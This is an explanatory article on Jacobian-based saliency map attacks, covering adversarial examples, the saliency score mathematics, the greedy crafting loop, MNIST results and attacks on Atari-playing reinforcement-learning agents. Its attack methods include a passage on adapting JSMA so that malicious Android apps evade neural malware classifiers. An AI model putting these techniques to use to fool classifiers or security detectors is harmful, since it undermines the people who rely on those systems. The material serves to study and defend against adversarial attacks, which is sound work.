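# Jacobian-based saliency map attacks on neural network classifiers and reinforcement-learning agents

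## Classifiers, policies and adversarial examples

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a few of the numbers that a neural network receives as input, so that the network gives an output the attacker chose. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced the method in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (November 2015) and tested it on a network that classifies handwritten digits. Other researchers have since applied it to agents, which are programs that take a sequence of actions, such as playing the video game Pong. In both settings, the attack gives input numbers a saliency score for how useful they are for reaching the attacker's goal, and changes the highest-scoring ones first.

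### What a classifier computes

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns one of a fixed set of labels, called classes. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image has 28 by 28 greyscale pixels. An MNIST classifier takes 784 features, each a pixel's brightness scaled to between 0 and 1, and returns one of ten classes.

The network passes the features through several layers of multiplication and addition, using weights set during training, and produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. A final function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network predicts the first class. Because the probabilities must sum to one, one can rise only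 if another falls, whereas all the logits can rise together.

The derivative of an output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes slightly and all other features stay fixed. If the feature is a pixel and the derivative is 3, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. If the derivative is negative, brightening the pixel lowers the output. A network with 784 features and ten outputs has 7,840 of these derivatives, and the table of them is the Jacobian, which Papernot and colleagues also call the forward derivative. Training uses the derivatives of the network's error with respect to its weights, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the input features.

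Papernot and colleagues illustrated the idea with a toy network that computes a logical AND of two inputs, so its output should be 1 only if both inputs round to 1. With inputs of 1 and 0.37, the output was 0.11, close to the correct 0. With inputs of 1 and 0.43, it was 0.95, although 0.43 still rounds to 0. The output rose about 14 times as much as the input. Where either input is near 0, the derivative is small, and an attacker would find it much harder to change the output. The derivatives therefore show where a small change to the input has a large effect.

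### Adversarial examples

The pair (1, 0.43) is a miniature adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong output. The idea is older than deep learning. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the early known cases to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name "adversarial examples" later, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (December 2013). They picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network assign that label, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. The search succeeded on every image they tried. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", though the alterations were almost invisible. Random noise was much less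 effective. On MNIST, one of their networks misclassified every adversarial image but still read about half of the digits correctly under noise so heavy that a person could hardly make them out.

Szegedy and colleagues also found that an adversarial example made on one network often works on another, a property called transfer. Images made to defeat a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused errors 20.3% of the time in a separate network with layers of 100 units. Random noise of greater average size caused no errors in the second network. Transfer was unreliable, with error rates ranging from 2% to 87% across pairs of networks.

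A targeted attack, such as JSMA, is meant to produce one particular wrong answer, the target class, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. Targeted attacks are harder, since an attacker who can reach every class can try them all and keep the result that needs the smallest change to the input.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute derivatives directly. JSMA needs this access but not the training data. (Most researchers still call this white-box, but NIST calls it "gray-box" and reserves "white-box" for full knowledge, including the training data.) In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. The attacker can estimate the derivatives from many queries, typically fewer than 1,000 for recent methods, according to NIST. Alternatively, the attacker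 can train a substitute network, attack it with full access, and rely on the resulting adversarial examples transferring to the target.

### Measuring the size of a change

"Altered slightly" needs a measure, and the choice of measure largely decides what an attack looks like. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three in common use. The L0 distance is the number of features that differ, whatever the size of each difference. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance: square the differences, add them up, take the square root. The L-infinity distance is the single largest difference. Take an image of four pixels with brightnesses 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and alter it in two ways:

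| Change | Result | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel up by 0.8 | 0.2, 0.5, **0.9**, 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Every pixel up by 0.1 | **0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.5** | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The first change is smaller by L0 but larger by L2 and L-infinity. The L2 ranking also depends on the size of the image. On an MNIST digit, raising all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L2 distance of 2.8, well above the 0.8 for the single bright pixel, while the L-infinity distance stays at 0.1. In colour images, each pixel consists of three features. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colours has changed, so their L0 figures are not directly comparable with counts of single features. They treat all three distance measures as reasonable but imperfect approximations of how different two images look to a person.

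An attack that keeps the L0 distance small is a sparse attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), presented in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, December 2014), instead changes every feature. It takes the derivative of the network's error J with respect to each feature, keeps only the sign, and moves each feature of the input x by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the error: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J), where ∇J is the list of derivatives. FGSM takes one step and does no search, so it needs very little computation.

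The fast gradient sign method works because many tiny changes add up. In a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of n features, moving each feature by ε in the direction that raises the score increases it by ε · m · n, where m is the average absolute weight. With 784 pixels, an m of 0.5 and an ε of 0.01, the score rises by 3.9, although each pixel moves by at most a hundredth of its range. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way. An ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, was enough to change how GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, labelled a photograph. On MNIST, with a much larger ε of 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

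To produce the same shift of 3.9 by changing only a few features, an attacker would have to push about eight features of average weight all the way from 0 to 1. With so few features changed, the attack depends heavily on picking the right ones.

### Why few changes matter

JSMA appeared eleven months after FGSM and nearly two years after the paper by Szegedy and colleagues. Papernot and colleagues wanted a small L0 distance, meaning few altered features, because they expected it to make attacks much easier on inputs such as malicious program files, which do not tolerate small changes to every feature. A slightly brighter photograph is still a photograph, but many features of a program cannot be changed slightly, since an application either uses a certain system call or does not.

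*Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, June 2016) adapted the Jacobian-based saliency map attack to Android applications. The dataset contained more than 120,000 applications, over 5,000 of them malicious. To keep the altered programs working, the researchers only added features. They also limited the number of additions and confined them to the manifest, a file in which an application declares its components and permissions. Even so, up to 85% of the malicious applications passed as harmless. The researchers built their own classifiers because they knew of no mature public malware detector based on neural networks, so the figure does not measure how well the attack would work against a commercial product. The result does show that a Jacobian-based attack can work where FGSM's small uniform shift is not allowed.

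### From single answers to sequences of actions

A reinforcement-learning agent acts in a sequence of steps, whereas a classifier produces a single output for each input. At each step, the agent receives an observation of the environment's state and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and moves to a new state. In Pong, the state includes the position and velocity of the ball, the observation is the picture on the screen, the actions move the paddle, and the reward is +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost.

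*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five places where an attacker can interfere with an agent: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy. JSMA is an attack on observations because it changes pixels in the image the agent uses to choose an action, while leaving the underlying state, such as the ball's position, unchanged.

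A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action from what it observes. In deep reinforcement learning, this rule is a neural network. The goal of training is a high return, the total reward over an episode, such as one game. Learning algorithms usually discount later rewards by multiplying them by a factor slightly below one for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a point won 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point won now.

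Some agents learn a policy directly. Others learn action values, also called Q-values. The value Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible from then on. The values at one step constrain those at the step before:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network trained to reduce the difference between the two sides of this equation. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest value.

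In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) built the first DQN and trained it on seven Atari games from screen images alone. Their input format became standard, and most attacks on game-playing agents assume it. The program converts each frame to greyscale, shrinks it and crops it to 84 by 84 pixels, then stacks the last four frames into one input. A single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving, but several consecutive frames give its approximate velocity, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes about Atari games generally. The stack has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 features, 36 times as many as an MNIST digit. The network has one output per available action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game.

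A reinforcement-learning agent's network can look much like a classifier. It takes a list of pixel values and outputs a score for each action, and the agent chooses the action with the highest score. An attacker can therefore replace "target class" with "target action" and reuse most of the attack method. Unlike a classifier's scores, however, the agent's scores estimate future reward. A wrong action, unlike a wrong label, also changes what the agent faces next, so the harm can compound, as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

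### The first attacks on trained policies

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, February 2017) reported the first test of adversarial examples on agents that had finished training. A month earlier, *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) had described an attack on an agent that was still learning. Huang and colleagues used FGSM against agents playing four Atari games, trained with DQN or with one of two algorithms that learn a policy directly, TRPO and A3C.

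DQN always takes the action with the highest value, so a minute change to the input almost never alters its choice, and the derivative that FGSM needs is zero nearly everywhere. To obtain a usable gradient, the researchers passed the action values through a softmax when computing the attack, leaving the agent unchanged. The attack was untargeted, meaning it pushed the policy away from its preferred action without targeting a particular alternative.

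In many cases an ε of 0.001 cut the agent's return by half or more. A change that small is lost when the picture is stored as an ordinary 8-bit image. Policies trained with all three algorithms were vulnerable, and those trained with DQN tended to be the most vulnerable. The evidence is limited to at most three policies for each pairing of game and algorithm and ten episodes per result, but return dropped in every game.

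One variant in the same study comes close to a sparse attack. Huang and colleagues capped the sum of all the changes (the L1 distance) rather than the change to each pixel, and concentrated the changes on the pixels with the most influence. For a full stack of frames and an ε of 0.001, this limit allows about 28 of the 28,224 features to change from black to white. At equal ε, this version did the most damage of the three they compared. In one Pong example, it added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the shot. Attacks computed on a policy from a different training algorithm were generally less effective, but for most games and algorithms the L1 version worked nearly as well as it did with full access to the target.

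## How the saliency score is computed

To choose which features to change, the attacker uses the chain rule to compute the Jacobian at the current input, then combines its entries into a score for each feature. Papernot and colleagues designed the score as a heuristic, and it behaves very differently depending on whether the Jacobian contains derivatives of the logits or of the softmax probabilities.

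### The forward derivative, layer by layer

Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds them up together with a constant, and passes the total through an activation function f. By the chain rule, the derivative of its output with respect to an input feature xᵢ is:

∂(neuron)/∂xᵢ = f′(total) × Σ [ weight × ∂(previous neuron)/∂xᵢ ]

Here f′ is the slope of the activation function, and the sum runs over the neurons of the previous layer. For the first layer, the sum runs over the input features, and the derivative of a feature is 1 with respect to itself and 0 with respect to any other. The first layer's derivatives therefore depend only on the weights and the input. The second layer's derivatives are computed from the first layer's, and so on up to the outputs. Repeating this for every feature gives the whole Jacobian. The network must have no loops, and its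 activation functions must be differentiable, which ordinary training also requires.

Training applies the same chain rule in the other direction, from the network's error back to the weights. FGSM also starts from the error, so it produces only one derivative per input feature. The Jacobian of an MNIST classifier contains ten per feature, one for each class, so the attacker can see which class scores a change would raise and which it would lower.

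The AND network from the previous section is small enough to write out. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons h₁ and h₂, and one output F. Every neuron uses the sigmoid φ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), whose slope is φ(1 − φ), and the added constants are all zero. Writing w₁₂ and w₂₂ for the weights from x₂ to the hidden neurons, and w₃₁ and w₃₂ for the weights from the hidden neurons to the output, the chain rule gives:

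∂F/∂x₂ = F(1 − F) × [ w₃₁ · h₁(1 − h₁) · w₁₂ + w₃₂ · h₂(1 − h₂) · w₂₂ ]

The factor F(1 − F) is largest, at 0.25, when the output is 0.5, and shrinks towards zero as the output nears 0 or 1. It is about 0.10 at the input (1, 0.37), where the output is 0.11, and about 0.05 at (1, 0.43), where the output is 0.95. The derivative therefore probably peaks between these two points, and Papernot and colleagues' plot shows a sharp spike there.

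The published outputs also give a rough estimate of the slope. An output of 0.11 corresponds to a total input of −2.09 to the last sigmoid, and an output of 0.95 to a total input of 2.94. The total rises by 5.03 while x₂ rises by 0.06 (the paper prints 0.05), or about 84 per unit. If that rate is constant, the derivative of the output is about 8 where the output is 0.11, 21 at the steepest point and 4 where the output is 0.95.

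A network with many input features has a derivative like this for each pair of feature and output. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026), which studies networks that replace simulations of heat and flow in nuclear systems, measures each input's total influence by combining its derivatives over all outputs. A sparse attack, which changes only a few inputs, can badly disrupt the prediction if those inputs have most of the influence, but if the influence is spread evenly, the attacker has to change many inputs together.

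### Two conditions and a product

Total influence is not enough for a targeted attack, because a feature can have a strong influence in the wrong direction. Saliency maps began as a way to visualise which pixels matter to a network's prediction, and Papernot and colleagues adapted them to an attacker's goal. For a target class t, two numbers describe each feature:

- α is the derivative of the target's output with respect to the feature.
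- β is the sum of the derivatives of all the other outputs with respect to the same feature.

The score for increasing a feature is:

S⁺ = 0 if α < 0 or β > 0; otherwise S⁺ = α × |β|

The first condition excludes features that would lower the target class's output when increased. The second excludes features that would raise the sum of the other outputs, so a feature can pass even if it raises another class's output, as long as the remaining outputs fall by more in total.

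An attacker can also decrease features, for example by darkening pixels. The score for this is the mirror image:

S⁻ = 0 if α > 0 or β < 0; otherwise S⁻ = |α| × β

Five invented features show how the two scores work:

| Feature | α | β | Score for increasing | Score for decreasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −4 | 16 | 0 |
| B | 7 | −1 | 7 | 0 |
| C | −3 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| E | −2 | −6 | 0 | 0 |

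Features A and B both widen the gap between the target and the sum of the other classes by 8 per unit of change, but A has the higher product because its effect is split evenly between raising the target and lowering the others. Papernot and colleagues describe high-scoring features as ones that raise the target, lower the other classes, or both. Strictly, a feature must do both to score above zero, since a feature with a large α and a β of zero has a product of zero.

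Feature D scores zero in both directions, even though it raises the target by 5 and all the other classes together by only 3, which would usually help the attacker. Whether such features exist depends on which outputs the attacker differentiates.

### Probabilities or logits

Suppose first that the outputs are the softmax probabilities. Since these always sum to one, their derivatives with respect to any feature sum to zero. It follows that β = −α for every feature. The second condition then rejects exactly the features that the first one rejects, and the score becomes:

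S⁺ = α² if α > 0, and 0 otherwise

Squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order, so the score ranks features by how fast they raise the target's probability. When α is negative, the score for decreasing a feature becomes α². Every feature with a non-zero derivative therefore passes in exactly one direction, and a table of this kind could contain only feature A, whose β is exactly −α.

Logits have no fixed sum, so α and β can take any combination of signs, and the second condition can exclude features that pass the first. However, part of what the second condition measures is unrelated to the network's answers. Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* that adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even if that amount varies with the input and so changes the logits' derivatives.

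Suppose a feature's derivatives in a three-class network are 2 for the target logit and −1 and −0.5 for the others. Then α is 2, β is −1.5, and the feature scores 3. Suppose a second network is the same except that every logit has an added amount that rises by 1 per unit of the feature. Its derivatives are 3, 0 and 0.5, so β is 0.5 and the feature scores zero. The two networks give identical probabilities for every input, but JSMA would treat the feature as useful in the first and useless in the second.

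Lerma and Lucas demonstrated the effect on VGG19, a large photograph classifier. They added the same term to every logit, and made that term depend on activity in the upper left corner of the picture. Heatmaps meant to show where the network had found an object moved to that corner when they were computed from the logits, but did not change when they were computed from the probabilities. Training would not remove such a term, because it has no effect on the error. The experiment tested a method for explaining predictions, but JSMA on logits uses the same kind of derivative.

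The exact link between the two kinds of derivative appears in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). For an ordinary softmax, with z for a logit and F for a probability, it is:

∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ = Fₜ × Σ Fₗ × (∂zₜ/∂xᵢ − ∂zₗ/∂xᵢ), summed over all classes l

The sum contains only differences between logit derivatives, so any term shared by all the logits cancels. Each non-target class is weighted by its current probability. If the network assigns 99% probability to its current prediction, the sum is therefore close to the target's logit derivative minus the predicted class's. The logit version of β instead weights all non-target classes equally.

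Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) point out in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* that a feature can satisfy both conditions on the logits and still lower the target's probability. For example, suppose the present class has a probability of 0.9, the target and a third class have 0.05 each, and their logits have derivatives of 3, 1 and −5 respectively. Then α is 1 and β is −2, so the feature passes with a score of 2. But the present class's logit rises faster than the target's, and the derivative of the target's probability is −0.075. β is negative only because the third class's logit falls steeply, and that class has little probability to lose. Combey and colleagues therefore weight the derivatives by the probabilities.

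Papernot and colleagues used the logits, which are the outputs of the last layer before the softmax. They reasoned that the softmax introduces extreme variations, which produce extreme derivatives and make the saliency map less accurate. They reported better results with the logits but gave no figures for the comparison.

The gradient can vary greatly in size between an original image and an adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from one to the other for 1,000 test images from each of two datasets. The target class's logit rose almost linearly, while its probability followed an S-shaped curve. For an attack objective that behaves like this probability, the average gradient was about one millionth near the original image and about one half near the adversarial example.

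This may not hurt the ranking. The tiny factor Fₜ in the formula above is the same for every feature, so it shrinks all the scores together without changing their order. The ranking suffers when the numbers become so small that the computer rounds them to zero.

Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, compared the softmax and logit versions. They increased pixels to their maximum and counted, for each image, only the target class that was easiest to reach. On an ordinary MNIST classifier, both versions always succeeded, but the softmax version changed 17.9 pixels on average and the logit version 52.0. The softmax version also needed fewer pixels on clothing pictures (17.5 against 45.1) and on small colour photographs (15.5 against 42.2).

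A later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), gives 34.8 pixels for the softmax version on MNIST, again counting only the easiest target, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But even the higher figure is well below 52.0, which suggests that the original preference for logits was wrong for ordinary classifiers.

The result reverses when the softmax is close to saturation. Wiyatno and Xu also attacked networks trained with defensive distillation, which makes the logits much larger and pushes the derivatives of the probabilities towards zero. On these networks, the softmax version succeeded on 0.1% of MNIST images and the logit version on all of them.

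### Why JSMA scores pairs

With logits, Papernot and colleagues found that very few single pixels met both conditions, so they scored pairs instead. To score a pair, the attacker adds the two values of α, adds the two values of β, and applies the same conditions and product to the totals. Their example has these two pixels:

| | α | β | Score for increasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
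| Second pixel | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |
| Pair | 4.5 | −5.9 | 26.55 |

The first pixel fails because it raises the other classes by a total of 0.1. The second fails because it slightly lowers the target. Together they pass because each offsets the other's small flaw, and the score is 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55. Larger groups would allow more such combinations, but the attacker would have many more groups to check.

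The example also shows that the single-feature rule can reject a useful pixel. If the 0.1 is spread evenly over nine other classes, each of their logits rises by about 0.01 while the target's rises by 5. Brightening the first pixel alone would then raise the target's probability, which helps an attacker who wants to change few pixels. Whether the second pixel also helps depends on which classes account for its −6. If those classes already have negligible probability, changing the second pixel slightly lowers the target's logit and adds to the number of changed pixels.

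Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, criticise the logit score on similar grounds. They object that it does not distinguish a change in a logit from −100 to −90, which leaves the probability near zero, from a fall in the largest logit from 10 to 0, which changes the answer completely. The score rejects a pixel that would raise the target's logit from 10 to 20 if the sum of the other logits would rise from −100 to −80, even when the whole increase comes from one class that moves from −40 to −20 and still has a probability near zero. Carlini and Wagner found it "perhaps surprising" that the attack works on ordinary networks at all.

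When the attacker uses probabilities, searching through all pairs of features has no advantage over sorting single features by α. Since β = −α for each feature, the score of a pair is (α₁ + α₂)² whenever the sum is positive, so the best pair is the two features with the highest α.

Wiyatno and Xu write the score in terms of softmax probabilities, then call it "overly strict" for single features because the sum of the other classes' derivatives often triggers a rejection. This explanation is correct for logits but not for probabilities. Because probabilities sum to one, that sum can be positive only when the feature lowers the target class's probability, and the first condition already rejects such features.

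An experiment by Carlini and Wagner is consistent with the algebra. To attack defensively distilled networks, they took derivatives of the probabilities, first dividing the logits by a constant so that the derivatives did not vanish. They also replaced the product with the difference α − β, which equals 2α for probabilities and gives the same ranking. Choosing one pixel at a time then worked as well as choosing pairs.

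### A local estimate for a large change

All of these scores rest on a first-order approximation. Near a given input x, a differentiable network behaves roughly like a linear one:

F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + J · δ

Here δ is the list of changes to the features and J is the Jacobian at x. *The Neural Echo* (2026), which analyses networks with ideas from signal processing, treats saliency maps and adversarial perturbations as uses of this linear formula. The approximation is good when δ is small, but the original JSMA raises each chosen pixel to full brightness, often from 0 to 1, and the derivative at 0 may poorly predict the effect of a change that large.

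The AND network shows both the moderate and the severe form of the error. At (1, 0.37), the estimated slope of 8 predicts that raising x₂ by 0.06 will raise the output by about 0.5. The actual rise is 0.84, because the curve steepens along the way. At (1, 0), the derivative is close to zero, so x₂ looks useless to an attacker who wants an output of 1. Yet setting x₂ to 1 takes the output from 0 to 1. (This would not be an adversarial example, since 1 is then the correct answer, but the estimate is wrong all the same.)

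The problem is worst for data that can only be 0 or 1. In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network, where a link either exists or does not. They illustrated the problem with ReLU, a common activation function that returns 0 for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Raising its input from 0 to 1 raises its output by 1, but software typically gives its slope at 0 as 0. The slope at a single point can also overestimate the effect of a change. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) plots the slope for four possible links over the interval from 0 to 1. The value at a single point overestimated the total effect for three of the links and underestimated it for the fourth.

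Wu and colleagues replaced the single derivative with integrated gradients, which average the derivative over several points between a starting value and an end value. When only one feature changes, the true average derivative multiplied by the size of the change equals the change in the output. This method requires more derivative calculations, and Wu and colleagues needed more points where the network was less linear. *eXIAA* (2025) describes the same technique as a remedy for saturation in ordinary saliency maps, where a feature matters but the local derivative is almost zero. *IWA* (2021) also favours it for attacks, citing an MNIST "4" on which the integrated gradients traced the edges in finer detail. However, this one example doesn't show that a more detailed map ranks features better.

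The score of a pair adds up the derivatives of its two pixels, which leaves out any interaction between them, although in a neural network the effect of one pixel usually depends on the other. The score also leaves out how much a pixel can still change. A pixel at 0.95 can gain only 0.05 in brightness, but it scores as highly as a black pixel with the same derivatives.

JSMA partly compensates by recomputing the Jacobian after every pair of changes, so each new choice is based on the current image. It does not undo earlier choices, so a pixel set to full brightness because of a poor estimate stays that way and counts towards the L0 distance.

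## The search loop and its results on handwritten digits

JSMA uses the pair score in a loop, changing two features at a time until the network outputs the target class or the attacker reaches a set limit. When Papernot and colleagues ran the loop on MNIST digits in 2015, it produced the target class in 97.10% of 270,000 attempts. Successful attempts changed about 32 of the 784 pixels on average. A later test on a more accurate network had a clearly lower success rate.

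### The crafting loop

The attacker starts with an image, a target class, the network's weights and two parameters. The parameter θ (theta) is the amount by which each chosen pixel changes. The maximum distortion, Υ (upsilon), is the largest percentage of pixels the attacker is willing to change. At the start, the search set contains every pixel. Each iteration then has five steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
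2. Score every pair of pixels in the search set.
3. Change both pixels of the highest-scoring pair by θ.
4. Remove each of these pixels from the search set if its brightness is now 0 or 1.
5. Run the network on the new image and check its label.

The attack succeeds as soon as the classifier predicts the target class, so the target's probability may be only slightly higher than the runner-up's. It fails if it reaches the maximum number of iterations or if the search set is empty. Before either happens, it can also run out of pairs that meet both conditions of the score. The original pseudocode has no rule for this case, but Wiyatno and Xu end the attack when it occurs.

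Since each iteration changes two pixels, the maximum distortion fixes the number of iterations. With Υ as a percentage, and rounding down:

maximum iterations = 784 × Υ / (2 × 100)

A limit of 14.5% gives 56.84, so the attacker can run 56 iterations and change at most 112 pixels, or 14.29% of the image.

Most of the computation goes into scoring pairs of pixels. The first iteration scores 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 pairs. If both chosen pixels leave the search set each time, the second iteration scores 305,371 pairs and the 56th scores 226,801, for a total of about 14.9 million over a full run. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of features, which makes the method impractical for large photographs.

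Papernot and colleagues set θ to +1, which takes any pixel to full brightness in one step. They had found that smaller or negative values increased the number of changed pixels. With a smaller θ, a pixel stays in the search set until it reaches full brightness, so the attacker can pick it several times. The limit then restricts the number of steps, and the attack may change fewer pixels than that.

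A smaller θ has the advantage of making each changed pixel less conspicuous. Wiyatno and Xu measured the trade-off with a variant that can brighten or darken pixels. They cut the step from 1 to 0.1 and capped the total change to any pixel at 0.5. On MNIST, the average number of changed pixels rose from 14.9 to 31.5, while the L2 distance fell from 3.04 to 1.71. *ARMOR* (2026), which combines several attacks against a classifier that labels images real or fake, also uses JSMA with an adjustable step and a cap on the change to each pixel.

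### A greedy search

The loop is a greedy search because the attacker takes the highest-scoring pair at each iteration and never undoes a choice. Papernot and colleagues call it a "best-first heuristic search without backtracking". It is fast but may change more pixels than necessary.

For example, suppose the target's logit must gain 10 points on the highest other logit. Changing pixel pair A would gain 6 points, and changing pair B or C would gain 5. B and C together would be enough, with only four pixels changed. The greedy search takes A first. If A affects the same neurons as B and C, those two pairs may then add only 2 points each, so the attacker has to change all three pairs, or six pixels.

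Checking every combination would avoid this problem, but there are about 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 32 pixels out of 784. In *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) proved that finding the smallest number of pixels that must be altered to change a network's answer is NP-hard. No known algorithm therefore solves every case efficiently, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

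An attacker can improve on the result of a greedy search by undoing unnecessary changes. Once Ruan and colleagues have an image that the network misclassifies, they look for changes it didn't need and reverse them. JSMA does not do this. In their comparison on MNIST, their method changed fewer pixels than JSMA on average, although the two methods also choose pixels differently.

### The 2015 experiment

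The network in the original experiment followed LeNet, an early design for reading handwritten digits. It had two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, followed by a layer of 500 neurons and a softmax over the ten classes. It correctly classified 98.93% of the training images and 99.41% of the test images.

Papernot and colleagues began with one image of each digit and no limit on distortion. They tried to make the network classify each image as each of the nine other digits, and all 90 attempts succeeded. The easiest required changing 2 pixels and the hardest 108.

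They also ran the attack on a blank image, with every pixel at 0. For the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5, the bright pixels formed a clearly recognisable digit. So, at least for these four classes, the saliency score picked out pixels that matter to a human reader as well as to the network.

The main experiment used 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets, with all nine wrong targets for each image, for a total of 270,000 attempts. θ was +1 and the distortion limit was 14.5%. The success rate was between 97.05% and 97.19% on all three sets, so whether the network had seen an image during training made no real difference. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, which takes about 16 iterations. The average was 4.44% with failed attempts included.

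The researchers chose the 14.5% limit after testing how different limits affected the success rate and finding that higher ones improved it little. Most of the 2.9% of attempts that failed, about 7,800 in total, would therefore also have failed with a slightly higher limit.

### Darkening pixels instead

When θ is −1, the attacker darkens pixels and uses the mirror-image score. This also worked for all 90 combinations in the small test without a limit, but it succeeded in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts in a larger test.

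Successful darkening attempts changed 3.62% of the pixels on average, slightly fewer than with brightening. This average leaves out the many failed attempts, so it does not mean that darkening requires fewer changes overall. If the limit was again 14.5% and every failed attempt reached it, the average over all attempts would be about 7.4%.

Papernot and colleagues suggest that darkening pixels removes information the network needs to recognise any digit. Another possible reason is that most of an MNIST image is already black and can't get darker. The score doesn't account for how much room a pixel has left to change, and the original pseudocode starts with every pixel in the search set. If the actual program did the same, it could have wasted iterations on black pixels. The later pseudocode by Combey and colleagues, which brightens pixels, excludes those already at full brightness from the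 start.

The limit on iterations probably matters too. Wiyatno and Xu set no limit and counted only the easiest target. In their tests, darkening with logit derivatives succeeded on 99.1% of MNIST images and changed fewer pixels than brightening (44.5 against 52.0). Darkening can therefore work well for an attacker who needs only some wrong answer, but brightening is better for getting a particular answer within 112 pixels.

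### Hard and easy digits

The success rate also depended on the source and target digits. Papernot and colleagues found that images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, while images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy. As targets, 1 and 7 were very hard to reach, and 0, 8 and 9 were easy.

The pattern among targets makes sense because the attack only brightens pixels. It can add the missing parts of an 8 to another digit, but it can't erase the loops of an 8 to leave a 1.

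The researchers tracked the class probabilities during the attack to find out where the difficulty arose. In the hard cases, the attack had to change more pixels before the network stopped classifying the image as the original digit. After that, reaching the target class took about as many further changes as in the easy cases. The researchers linked the extra initial changes to the network's confidence, which was higher for some digits than for others.

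A success rate measured at one limit says nothing about how quickly the attack succeeds below that limit. The researchers therefore defined a hardness measure for each pair of a source class s and a target class t. They ran the attack at nine distortion limits, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels, with 9,000 attempts at each. For each limit k, they recorded the success rate τₖ and the average distortion εₖ. The hardness is the area under the curve of distortion against success rate:

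H(s, t) ≈ Σ (τₖ₊₁ − τₖ) × (εₖ₊₁ + εₖ) / 2

Here is the calculation for two invented pairs of digits, using three limits:

| | Success rates | Average distortions | Hardness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pair | 0.5, 0.9, 1.0 | 1%, 2%, 3% | 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.85 |
| Hard pair | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 1%, 4%, 8% | 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.4 |

The measure can understate hardness because it adds up distortion only over the success rates that the attack reaches. If a pair had a success rate of 0.1 at every limit, the differences between successive success rates would all be zero, and so would its hardness, even though the attack fails 90% of the time. This probably had little effect on the MNIST results, since the highest limit allowed about 300 changed pixels and few attempts would still have failed.

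Hardness is also expensive to measure, because someone has to carry out thousands of attacks first. A defender would prefer to know in advance which images are vulnerable. For this purpose, Papernot and colleagues proposed the adversarial distance, which needs only the saliency scores from the first iteration:

A(x, t) = 1 − (share of features with a score above zero)

In practice, the adversarial distance is the fraction of feature pairs that do not have a positive score for a given target. If a quarter of the pairs have a positive score, the distance is 0.75. A value close to 1 means that the attacker has few useful pairs to choose from, so the attack is likely to be hard.

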